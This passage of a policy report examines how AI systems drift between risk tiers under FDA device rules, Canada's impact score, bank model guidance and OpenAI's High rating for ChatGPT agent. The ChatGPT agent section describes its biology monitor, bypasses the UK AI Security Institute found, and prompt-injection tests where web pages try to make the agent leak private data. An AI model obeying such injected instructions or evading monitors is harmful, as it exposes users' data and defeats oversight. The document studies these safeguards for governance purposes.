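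The public descriptions of the plans also have gaps. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the 43 plans had all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a test protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. The FDA may hold fuller versions, but hospitals have to rely on the public descriptions.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. Some manufacturers may simply not retrain their models. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) notes that little was known about how often AI devices change, partly because company and product names vary between FDA records, making successive versions hard to link.

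### The European guidance

The closest EU equivalent to the FDA's four questions is MDCG 2020-3, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national regulators. Its scope is much narrower. Devices certified under the EU's older rules can stay on sale during a transition period as long as their design and intended purpose do not change significantly, and MDCG 2020-3 helps manufacturers decide which changes are significant. The software changes it lists as significant include changing an algorithm and replacing a required user input with automatic control. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidance applies only to these older certificates. For devices certified under the current rules, the main checks on changes are the manufacturer's quality system and the notified body. Medical device law has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial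 modification", so a manufacturer cannot assume that a change its notified body accepts as routine is also minor under the AI Act. The transition rule gives manufacturers a reason to leave old devices unchanged, much as the AI Act's exemption for older systems does.

### Chains of predecessor devices

The FDA's baseline stays fixed between clearances. But each new 510(k) device only has to be equivalent to its predicate, which may itself have been cleared as equivalent to an even older device.

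The best-known example of such a chain is the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's claims of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than five decades, to early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. Each device was similar enough to an earlier one to be cleared, but this didn't show that the final combination of parts was safe.

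*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies bio-creep, the gradual decline of software through a series of approved updates. Suppose a program detects 95% of tumours, and a regulator accepts any update that is at most one percentage point worse than the previous version. After five updates the program could be down to 90%, although every version passed. If the regulator applied the same margin to the original version instead, it would reject the second update, at 93%. Requiring each version to be at least as good as the last would not fully solve the problem. Tests use a limited number of patients, so a slightly worse version will sometimes pass by luck and become the standard for the next.

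AI devices already have their own predicate chains, many of which began with a device that did not use AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) examined devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third originated from non-AI devices in the first generation. Almarie and colleagues counted 141 different main predicates among the devices cleared in 2024, and 50 of them (35%) were not AI-based. The FDA checks whether a new technology raises different questions of safety, but an older program with fixed rules provides little evidence about how a trained model will handle patients unlike those in its training data.

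The predicates had a median age of 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain of predicates could go through five generations in 11 years. A new device may therefore rely on a predicate whose rarer errors doctors have not yet had time to discover.

Neither study shows that AI devices have become less accurate along these chains, and public records often lack the figures needed to check. Of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, only 49 had summaries that gave both sensitivity and specificity.

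### The case for the system

The FDA's main defence is that other controls apply even when a change needs no new submission. Manufacturers must review, test and document every change to a device's design. Since February 2026 these duties have followed an international standard. A note now included in the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the companion guidance for other kinds of change, describes the standard's requirements as substantially similar to the old ones. By law, the FDA must also use the least burdensome way of establishing that a device is equivalent to its predicate.

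Reviewing every change would be slow. Almarie and colleagues found that the median 510(k) for an AI device took 151 days in 2024. If every correction took that long, patients would be left with faulty software for five months after the manufacturer knew how to fix it.

Comparing a device with its predicate has practical advantages too. Regulators can draw on experience with a product already in use, and manufacturers do not need a full clinical trial for each small improvement. The median review under De Novo, the pathway for devices without a predicate, took 372 days. These advantages do not prevent a manufacturer from also holding a new version to the original targets, as Fibresolve's test protocol shows.

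Industry has resisted stricter rules. The law firm Sidley (2017) recounts that in 2011 the FDA proposed new guidance on changes, which manufacturers said would increase the number of submissions exponentially. Congress forced the FDA to withdraw the proposal in 2012. The version the FDA eventually published in 2017 kept the basic format of the 1997 guidance.

The system depends on manufacturers applying the test honestly. Almarie and colleagues cite a review that found nearly a fifth of the AI devices marketed in the United States were described as having capabilities outside their cleared indications. This is close to tier drift, because a doctor may rely on a function the FDA has never reviewed while the device's recorded status stays the same.

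### A permitted update in a chain of four systems

Even an honest manufacturer can miss a danger that arises from how devices interact. In CERRE's example, a hospital has four linked systems, and its information system passes results from one to the next. Each of the four has passed its own conformity assessment and works acceptably by itself, but one vendor's update may weaken another vendor's ward alarms.

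System A estimates a patient's risk of death or a major complication within 30 days. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, using more cautious recommendations for patients whom A rates as high-risk. System C monitors ward patients for deterioration, with tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients to avoid too many alarms for staff. System D helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly using C's estimates.

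The planned update recalibrates A, making it more accurate for the elderly. CERRE warns that B and C may then receive inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them.

A more accurate version of A could still harm a patient. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old version overestimated the risk for fit 80-year-olds and gave one of them a score of 12%, in a hospital that treats anything above 10% as high-risk. The new version gives her a more accurate 7%. B now suggests a less cautious anaesthetic dose for her, and C waits longer before sounding an alarm. The vendors of B and C had tested their products with the extra safety margin that the old overestimate gave elderly patients.

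| System | What its vendor changed | Effect of A's update | Review under FDA-style rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: risk before surgery | Recalibrated the model | More accurate scores for elderly patients | Tests under the change plan, but no new submission |
| B: anaesthetic advice | Nothing | May be less cautious with some patients | None |
| C: ward alarms | Nothing | May sound later for some patients | None |
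| D: beds and discharge | Nothing | May free a bed or suggest discharge too early | None |

The FDA's four questions are all about changes a manufacturer makes to its own device. A's vendor can answer them correctly, because its product has improved and has passed its planned tests. The other three vendors have changed nothing, so they have no reason to consider the questions. Comparing each system with its last cleared version would not help either, because B, C and D are identical to theirs.

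An example in the FDA's 2017 guidance shows how a connected device can prompt a check. A patient monitor uses another company's blood oxygen sensor, and that company releases a new version. The new sensor sends a different version number, so the monitor's manufacturer has to change its own software to accept it, and must assess that change. In CERRE's hospital, A's new scores arrive in the same format as before. If A also sent a version number for its calibration, B and C could reject scores from an unfamiliar version until their vendors had tested them.

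A's vendor may notify its users about the update, but those users are the hospital's staff, not the companies that make B and C. The vendor could reasonably say it does not know which other products use its scores. CERRE considers the AI Act's rules on supplier cooperation and monitoring after release particularly relevant, but finds it unclear how the companies should share responsibility.

The hospital is best placed to notice the problem because it connected the four systems. Before switching to the new version of A, it could run last month's patient data through both versions and check whether B's suggested doses or the timing of C's alarms change. No single vendor could easily run this test, since it requires all the systems and the hospital's own data.

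### What carries over to general agents

Parts of the FDA's method would suit office AI agents. The engineering company that gradually turned an assistant for searching manuals into an agent could have compared each new version with the one its assessor saw. By the time the IT team proposed the payroll connection, the comparison would have shown that the assistant could write to a database, remember conversations and act without approval. Turning off the approval button would also have raised question 3, because it removed a safeguard. But the company would need a broader definition of significant harm, because a wrong salary or a lost promotion causes no physical injury.

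Question 4 is much harder to apply to an agent. A medical device has a narrow purpose and usually a measured baseline, such as how often it detects one disease, and the manufacturer can repeat the measurement after an update. General-purpose systems usually lack such a baseline. An AI office assistant may draft letters in one department and check invoices in another, and an update could improve the letters while making the invoice checks worse.

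Change plans would be difficult for the same reason. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, but replacing the model behind a general assistant changes the assistant's behaviour in more ways than any list could cover. Device rules also assume that one manufacturer controls the design, whereas several departments changed the engineering company's assistant or its use.

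The FDA now faces similar problems with medical devices that use generative AI. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA, in a discussion paper that year, suggested repeating benchmark tests on modified devices and asked how to evaluate a software agent that supervises another system. The article focuses on developers who use a language model as a judge to choose between possible updates. The FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges, so the article proposes that manufacturers also conduct an independent clinical evaluation of the chosen update.

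An office has no clinical results to measure, but it could choose a fixed set of its own tasks when it approves an agent and repeat them after every update. The set would need to include attempts to make the agent do things it is not supposed to do. Even these tests would not have covered the engineering company's use of the assistant to check trainees' answers unless someone had known that the training department was using it that way.

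## Canada's impact score and banks' model tiers

Under the FDA's rules, a manufacturer must judge whether a change to its device could be significant. Canada's federal government relies more on a numerical score. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people or businesses, its staff complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and their answers produce a score that determines the system's risk tier. Banks also sort their statistical models into tiers, but mostly by judgement.

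### How the Canadian score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk in six areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, the groups served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who built the system and who answers for it |
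| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs and whether it learns in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and how reversible they are |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, bias |

The points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultations, audit trails and ways for people to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more) deducts 15% from the raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing.

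The impact level depends on the final score as a percentage of the maximum: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76%. Good mitigation can lower a system's level. For example, a raw score of 140 is 83% of the maximum, which is Level IV, but the mitigation deduction reduces it to 119, or 70%, which is Level III.

The next table lists the main requirements for each level under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it applied in 2024. The Secretariat has since revised the directive, but its current guidance still bases the requirements for peer review and human involvement on the level. A 2025 guide from the Government of Canada keeps the minimum of one outside expert for Levels II and III.

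| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert, or a peer-reviewed article | Same as Level II | Two experts, or a peer-reviewed article |
| Notice to the people affected | None | A plain-language notice | A notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
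| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

The boundary between Levels II and III matters most to the people affected, because at Levels I and II the software may refuse an application without any official looking at it.

### Four small changes to an invented system

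Suppose a department uses a program to handle applications for a home insulation grant. The program approves or refuses simple applications by itself and passes the rest to officers. Its raw score is 79, and its mitigation score of 50 is too low for the deduction. The maximum score and the level boundaries are official, but the program and the points for each change are invented.

| Change | Points added | Score | Share of 169 | Level |
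|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | – | 79 | 46.7% | II |
| The program starts reading letters that applicants attach | 3 | 82 | 48.5% | II |
| It takes income data from another department | 2 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| The grant opens to tenants, many of them disabled | 4 | 88 | 52.1% | III |
| The program starts learning from officers' decisions | 3 | 91 | 53.8% | III |

The third change moves the system into Level III, where an official must make any decision to refuse a tenant. The department must also publish a description of the system, send staff on training courses and get the deputy head's approval. If nobody recalculates the score, the system will keep refusing tenants automatically, and those tenants will not know that an official should have made the decision.

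Now suppose the department's policy requires a new assessment only for "large" changes, defined as ten points or more. None of the four changes qualifies. Measuring against the original score, as the FDA does with its fixed baseline, would help, but it would still trigger the new assessment too late, because the total increase is nine points after the third change and twelve after the fourth. To catch the crossing in time, the department has to recalculate the total after every change and check it against the boundary. This should not take long, since most answers stay the same.

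Losing the mitigation deduction can raise the score more than any of these changes. If the department had earned 62 mitigation points, its final score after all four changes would be 77.35, or 45.8%, and the program would still be in Level II. If the department then stopped a regular bias check and its mitigation score fell to 61, the final score would rise to 91. That increase of 13.65 points is more than the four changes added combined, although the program itself would be the same.

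### When departments have to reassess

The directive is stricter than the invented department's policy. Subsection 6.1.3 requires departments to review, approve and update their published assessments on a schedule, "including following changes to system functionality or scope of use". The Government of Canada's 2021 version required an update after such changes but no scheduled review. If nobody recognised a change as relevant, the assessment stayed as it was, whereas a scheduled review gives the department another chance to notice the change.

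Departments choose how often to hold these reviews. The Secretariat suggests more frequent ones for systems that affect many people, work in a fast-changing environment or are rated Level III or IV. The last criterion works poorly for tier drift, because the insulation program would still be Level II on paper and might get fewer reviews just when it needed one.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after significant changes, such as upgrading a system's analytical capabilities, changing the population it affects or using it for another service. Security patches, regular maintenance, a move to another host and retraining that leaves the system's capabilities much the same do not count. Because the guide sorts changes by kind rather than size, opening the grant to tenants would need a new assessment even though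 it adds only four points. The new income data appear on neither list. A department might reasonably treat them as insignificant under the guide, although subsection 6.1.3 has no significance threshold.

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for the assessment. That official would know that tenants had become eligible for the grant, but might not hear that an update had enabled the software to read letters.

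Departments publish their results, so outsiders can see the answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps manage the employment insurance workload lists a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and Level I. On the current scale, 30 points is 18%, and the model would need 14 more points to reach Level II. It could therefore change more than the insulation program did without facing any new requirements.

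A published result records a department's answers at one time. To tell whether the department should have updated it, an outsider would need to know how the system had changed since then, and the people most likely to know that work for the department. Outsiders therefore find it much harder to check whether a department has met its duty to update a result than whether it has met its duty to publish one.

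Comparing two results for the same system can also be misleading, because the questionnaire changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, compared with 65 and 41 now. A department that updates an old assessment may get a different impact level even if the system is the same. To tell whether the system or the questionnaire caused the difference, the department would also have to answer the new questions for the old version of the system.

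### How the score can mislead

The score depends on departments knowing the answers and giving them honestly. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as do tools from Dubai and Ghana. The Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, displays the score, and a team can fill it in as many times as it likes. This is useful in the design phase, when a team may find that leaving out a sensitive data source keeps its system at a lower level. But a team with 88 points can just as easily look for an answer it can soften to lower the score.

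The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never asked its vendor how the software uses protected characteristics could therefore get a lower score than one that asked and received a worrying answer. Assigning the highest score instead would give departments a reason to find out. The Secretariat does tell departments to be ready to provide evidence for their answers, and publication may discourage the most implausible ones.

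The questionnaire also captures some kinds of change better than others. Its published outline covers data and effects on people in detail. It also covers how far a system assists or replaces an official's judgement, which is part of the system's autonomy. The outline does not mention which tools a system can call or what it retains between sessions. If the insulation program gained a tool for paying out grants, some of the added risk might be recorded under "capabilities" or "economic interests", but only if the person filling in the form thought to include it there.

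Adding up points also leaves out how features interact. If each question has a fixed value, connecting the engineering company's assistant to payroll adds the same number of points whether or not the assistant can already write to a database and remember conversations.

A system gets a score only if someone recognises that the directive applies. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, with exceptions such as the Canada Revenue Agency, and only decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Within those limits, it includes generative AI and applies even when an officer makes the final decision. For example, it covers a summary of a client's information that helps an officer decide on eligibility. By contrast, a purely factual summary of a CV may be exempt from the high-risk tier under the EU's draft guidelines.

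A chatbot that only directs people to government websites is out of scope. If staff later let it tell people whether they qualify for a benefit, it would probably come into scope, but there would be no earlier score to compare with the new one. Scoring is therefore much less useful for detecting drift in systems that start out of scope than in systems that move between levels.

### Materiality at American banks

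Banks use models to estimate things like how likely a borrower is to default. From 2011, American supervisors' main guidance on these models was a letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under the new guidance, banks assess models without points or numbered tiers. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much its output affects business decisions, for instance through the size of the loan portfolio it covers. The bank then considers inherent risk, which rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. More material models warrant more rigorous testing and oversight.

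Suppose a bank builds a model to forecast how many customers will miss a payment next month, so it can staff its phones. The bank considers the model immaterial. A year later, the lending department starts using the same forecasts to cut customers' credit limits. The model is as accurate as before, but its errors, which used to leave a few employees idle, can now cause a family to lose access to credit.

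The guidance addresses this drift in two places. A bank may need to do little more with an immaterial model than list it and monitor its performance, but that monitoring includes conditions under which the model's use could become material. When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, sound practice is to consider further analysis of the new use and to review whether existing controls are still adequate. Someone in the bank still has to notice the new use, such as the lending department using the forecasts.

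The agencies set no fixed interval for rechecking a model. The timing depends on the model's purpose and method, and on how often and how extensively it changes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate every model annually. It mentions this earlier advice in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin on the new guidance.

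The guidance is also not binding, and the agencies say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely. The agencies justify this flexibility by rightly pointing out that the same model can be risky at one bank and unimportant at another. But the flexibility also lets a bank set its threshold for a material change wherever it likes, and a supervisor has little basis for objecting until something goes wrong.

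### Independent reassessment at British banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, expects more formal tiers. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA had updated the statement by August 2026, so the current wording may differ in places from the 2023 text.

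Under the 2023 text, a firm rates each model separately for materiality and complexity. Materiality depends on size measures, such as the number of customers affected, and on the model's importance to business decisions. Complexity depends on the data, the method and how extensively the firm uses the model, and can also reflect how hard its results are to explain. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23*, firms can choose which factors are relevant to complexity.

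Three of the PRA's expectations would help with the payment forecasts. First, the bank's model inventory should compare each model's intended use with its actual use, so an up-to-date entry would show the lending department's new use. Second, the model's owner is accountable for keeping it in the correct tier, and its users for keeping to its intended purpose. Third, whenever the bank revalidates the model, someone independent should reassess its tier and check whether the information behind the tier is still accurate.

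However, the tier also determines how often the bank validates the model, so a model wrongly left in a low tier may go longest without the review that would correct its tier, much like the insulation program. The PRA expects firms to have procedures for material changes between validations, but firms write their own criteria for what is material. Several small changes could each fall short of those criteria, as they did in the Canadian example. The PRA also expects firms to review their whole tiering approach periodically, which might reveal the problem, although that review is mainly about whether the method works.

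### Generative AI and agents in banking

The American guidance of April 2026 covers ordinary statistical models and AI, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly evolving. Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to decide on controls for those excluded systems.

Because of the exclusion, a system can fall outside the guidance by gaining abilities. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to estimate whether a card payment is fraudulent, and an employee decides whether to block the card. The guidance covers the model. If the bank replaces both the model and the employee with an AI agent that investigates the payment and blocks the card by itself, the new system falls outside the guidance although it can do more harm. If the bank keeps the model and adds an agent that acts on its estimates, the guidance covers only the model.

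The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. (The title follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what people usually call AI.) The OCC suggests classifying a system by the potential consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

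The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors that a bank might consider, including whether an action is reversible, the scope of the system's permissions and its dependence on other systems. These factors match the changes that turned the engineering company's search assistant into an agent much more closely than Canada's questionnaire does. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after material changes, but the framework creates no requirements for banks and doesn't specify which changes are material.

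Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so many banks may encounter these tiers before the OCC's.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) applies its principles to all models that inform business decisions "regardless of technology", and its definition of a model includes those with qualitative output. A language model that summarises a company's accounts for a loan officer would probably qualify. The definition fits agents less well, because the PRA describes a model's output as an estimate, forecast, prediction or projection, which does not cover an action such as making a payment. A firm could treat the agent's underlying model as covered and still assign its tier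 without considering what the agent is allowed to do. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers, has begun to address agents separately. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 23 November 2026, sets out its expectations for firms and technology providers that develop or deploy them.

### Scores or judgement

A score makes tier drift easier to detect because it adds up the effects of separate changes. An experienced validator who reviewed the insulation program's four changes one by one might sensibly approve each without considering their combined effect. With the questionnaire, anyone can see that the score has risen from 84 to 88 and crossed the boundary. A refused applicant's lawyer can also challenge the score, whereas a bank's view that a model is "not material" is much harder to dispute from outside.

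Judgement works better than a questionnaire when a system changes in a way the questions don't cover. A validator can see that a payment tool makes a program's other weaknesses more serious, and can raise its tier immediately. But validators are usually colleagues of the people who want the change, and without a fixed boundary they can always decide that a given change is too small to matter. The PRA tries to limit this pressure by requiring validators to be independent. The American agencies likewise want reviewers with enough standing in the bank to force changes.

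An organisation could use the score to trigger a review and leave the final decision to a person. It would recalculate the score after each change to a system, and a reviewer would examine any system that crossed a tier boundary or came within a few points of one. The reviewer could raise the tier freely but would have to publish a reason for lowering it, which would make gaming the score less attractive.

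Judging by the OCC's factors, a change should go to the reviewer regardless of the total score if it gives the system a new permission to act, lets it do something nobody can undo, or removes a human check. For example, giving the insulation program a tool for paying out grants might add only three points and leave it well inside its level, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether a program that reads letters from strangers should be able to send them money.

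## ChatGPT agent: a new product that was moved to a higher tier at launch

OpenAI moved ChatGPT agent to a higher risk tier when it launched the product on 17 July 2025, whereas in most of the earlier cases a system gained new abilities while its tier stayed the same. The agent could browse the web, run code and read users' files. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk, and the company gave it that rating before its tests had shown that the higher tier was necessary.

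### What "High" means

The companies that build the most advanced models set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, whereas the EU AI Act's tiers for AI systems depend mostly on what a system is for.

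OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help than 2021 tools did in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A Critical model could create a new kind of threat, so it also needs safeguards during development.

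Until 2025, OpenAI argued that severe risks were low because its models were limited. Once it classifies a model as High, it can no longer rely on that argument and has to show that its safeguards keep those risks low.

The framework also applies to some changes after release. OpenAI retests a model if significant new features or other changes, such as letting customers retrain it, mean that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers the change.

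### The agent and its test results

ChatGPT agent combined two existing products: deep research, which writes reports from many web pages, and Operator, which clicks and types in a browser. OpenAI added a terminal for running code and connections to outside accounts such as Google Drive. The agent ran on a new model from the same family as the earlier o3.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results. On 350 questions about virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. It scored highest of the models tested at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but still below the median of 42% for scientists with PhDs. Seven outside experts found its biological knowledge close to a specialist's, but also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

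OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two quizzes about making biological weapons. On one, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% with ordinary search engines. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. The study could detect only large effects. The participants also appear to have used the agent with its safeguards on, so the results reveal little about what the model could do without them.

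OpenAI acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune therefore overstated the finding when it reported that the rating "means" the agent can do this. OpenAI chose the higher tier as a precaution, because its previous models were close to the threshold and several small improvements could together put a model over it. The FDA similarly asks device manufacturers to consider the cumulative effect of small changes. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, which works on biosecurity, praised the decision as a model for other developers.

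### How much the tools contributed

OpenAI changed the model and the tools at the same time, so the results in the system card cannot fully separate their effects. The best evidence comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which tested a version of the agent trained not to refuse. It found the agent better than o3 on tasks where finding and combining sources helps a lot, and about as good where it helps little. On ten hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, the agent got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent did no better than o3.

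Partway through SecureBio's testing, the product apparently changed, and the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long series of searches and code runs. The agent's scores then fell below o3's on the two sets of questions SecureBio was using at the time. Each set had only ten questions, and other things may have changed too, but the drop fits SecureBio's other findings.

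Most of the improvement in biology therefore seems to have come from the agent's tools and its training in using them, and little from deeper knowledge. Browsing improved results somewhat on a test of practical laboratory know-how, but not on a test of reproducing AI research papers, even though the papers' code was online.

However, the tools were probably not the only reason for the higher tier. In June 2025, before the launch, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. It also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High when it released the model that August. The tools may only have brought the change forward by a few weeks.

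### Why test results depend on tools

A capability test measures a model together with the tools, instructions and amount of computing it is given. A search tool lets the model look up information it lacks, and a terminal lets it test its own code.

With more computing power, a model can make more attempts at a problem. If each attempt is independent and has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 72%. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent 12 attempts at each of its hacking puzzles for this kind of reason, since a patient attacker needs to succeed only once.

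Better instructions can matter just as much. In OpenAI's two simulated network attacks, ChatGPT agent and two earlier models all failed, both on their own and with a rough plan. When given part of the solution code, all three succeeded most of the time. The code handled much of the task, but the models were the same in every condition.

Tools can also inflate a score, because a model with a browser may find a test's published answers instead of solving the problems. OpenAI had earlier reported a score of 43% for o3 with browsing on the laboratory protocol test, but the score fell after the company removed more of these cases.

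For these reasons, OpenAI's framework calls for tests with the best available tools and settings, and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must also use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, for instance by adapting its tools, computing time and prompts. Even so, a developer can test only with the tools that exist at the time, and customers may connect the model to better ones a few months later.

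### The safeguards and what they leave out

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse to help with biological weapons and added a two-stage monitor that checks all of its traffic, including its calls to tools. A fast classifier flags biology content, and a reasoning model classifies it as dangerous or safe. In OpenAI's tests, the first stage caught 96% of biology content, and the second caught about 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set. OpenAI can also ban users. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven ways to bypass the safeguards across many requests, and OpenAI patched them.

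Other safeguards covered the agent's tools. The agent asks for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. OpenAI restricted the terminal's internet access and turned off memory, because a web page could contain hidden instructions to leak what the agent remembered. It said it might revisit both restrictions. If OpenAI turned memory back on, the agent would no longer match the version described in the system card, although its biology rating would stay the same.

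The rating doesn't cover the most direct danger of the tools, which is that the agent can read a stranger's web page while it has access to the user's email. The framework tracks only severe harm, so the theft of a user's email would not affect the agent's tier. In tests where a page tried to make it fetch private data and send it away, the agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. These tests covered only the model, without the product's other protections.

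### Later launches

By 2026 the focus of OpenAI's classifications had shifted to cybersecurity. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. Under the 2025 framework, one way to reach that level is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) likewise reports that Astra's rating applies "given the appropriate tools and access". A rating defined this way covers the model with tools, so it should already account for tools added later.

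The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In practice, OpenAI drew up stricter security controls, paused the work on Astra that did not meet them and let the rest continue. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It now monitors Astra whenever the model runs with tools, and estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

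OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Astra already had the highest cybersecurity rating, so these agents could not raise it, however much more they did without supervision. Reviewers of a top-tier model therefore have to ask whether its safeguards are still adequate.

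### When the EU's code requires a new report

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that signs up gives the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The chapter's examples include giving the model more tools, letting it use more computing power when it runs, and integrating it into AI systems in new ways.

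| Situation | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update | It must finish the new risk assessment and the report before releasing the change |
| The developer learns of another reason for an update, such as a serious incident | A reasonable time after learning of it |
| The model is among the developer's most capable on the market | At least every six months, unless its abilities and tools are unchanged, a more capable model is due within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier model |
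| The developer has completed an update | The AI Office must get access within five business days; the developer can delay by up to 15 business days if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report |

If a developer gave a browser to a model already covered by a report, and this materially changed the model's risks, the developer would have to reassess them before release. The code is stricter here than the Act's high-risk rules for AI systems, under which a new tool does not by itself make office software high-risk. But the developer still decides whether a change is material, so it could make a series of small additions without ever considering one large enough to require a reassessment. The six-monthly update should catch some of these, because any change to a leading model's tools or abilities can make that update due.

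### The one-third compute test

The European Commission uses a very different test for companies that modify someone else's model. Under its guidelines for general-purpose models, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

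Suppose a software company licenses a model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train. The company would pass the threshold if it used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to modify the model. Retraining the model on the company's own documents might take 10<sup>23</sup>, or 1% of the threshold. Connecting it to a browser, a terminal and a laboratory's ordering system takes no training, though SecureBio's results suggest that such tools can improve a model's performance on dangerous tasks. A regulator could argue that the threshold is only indicative and that tools can change a model's systemic risk, but the argument would probably fail because the company hasn't changed the model itself.

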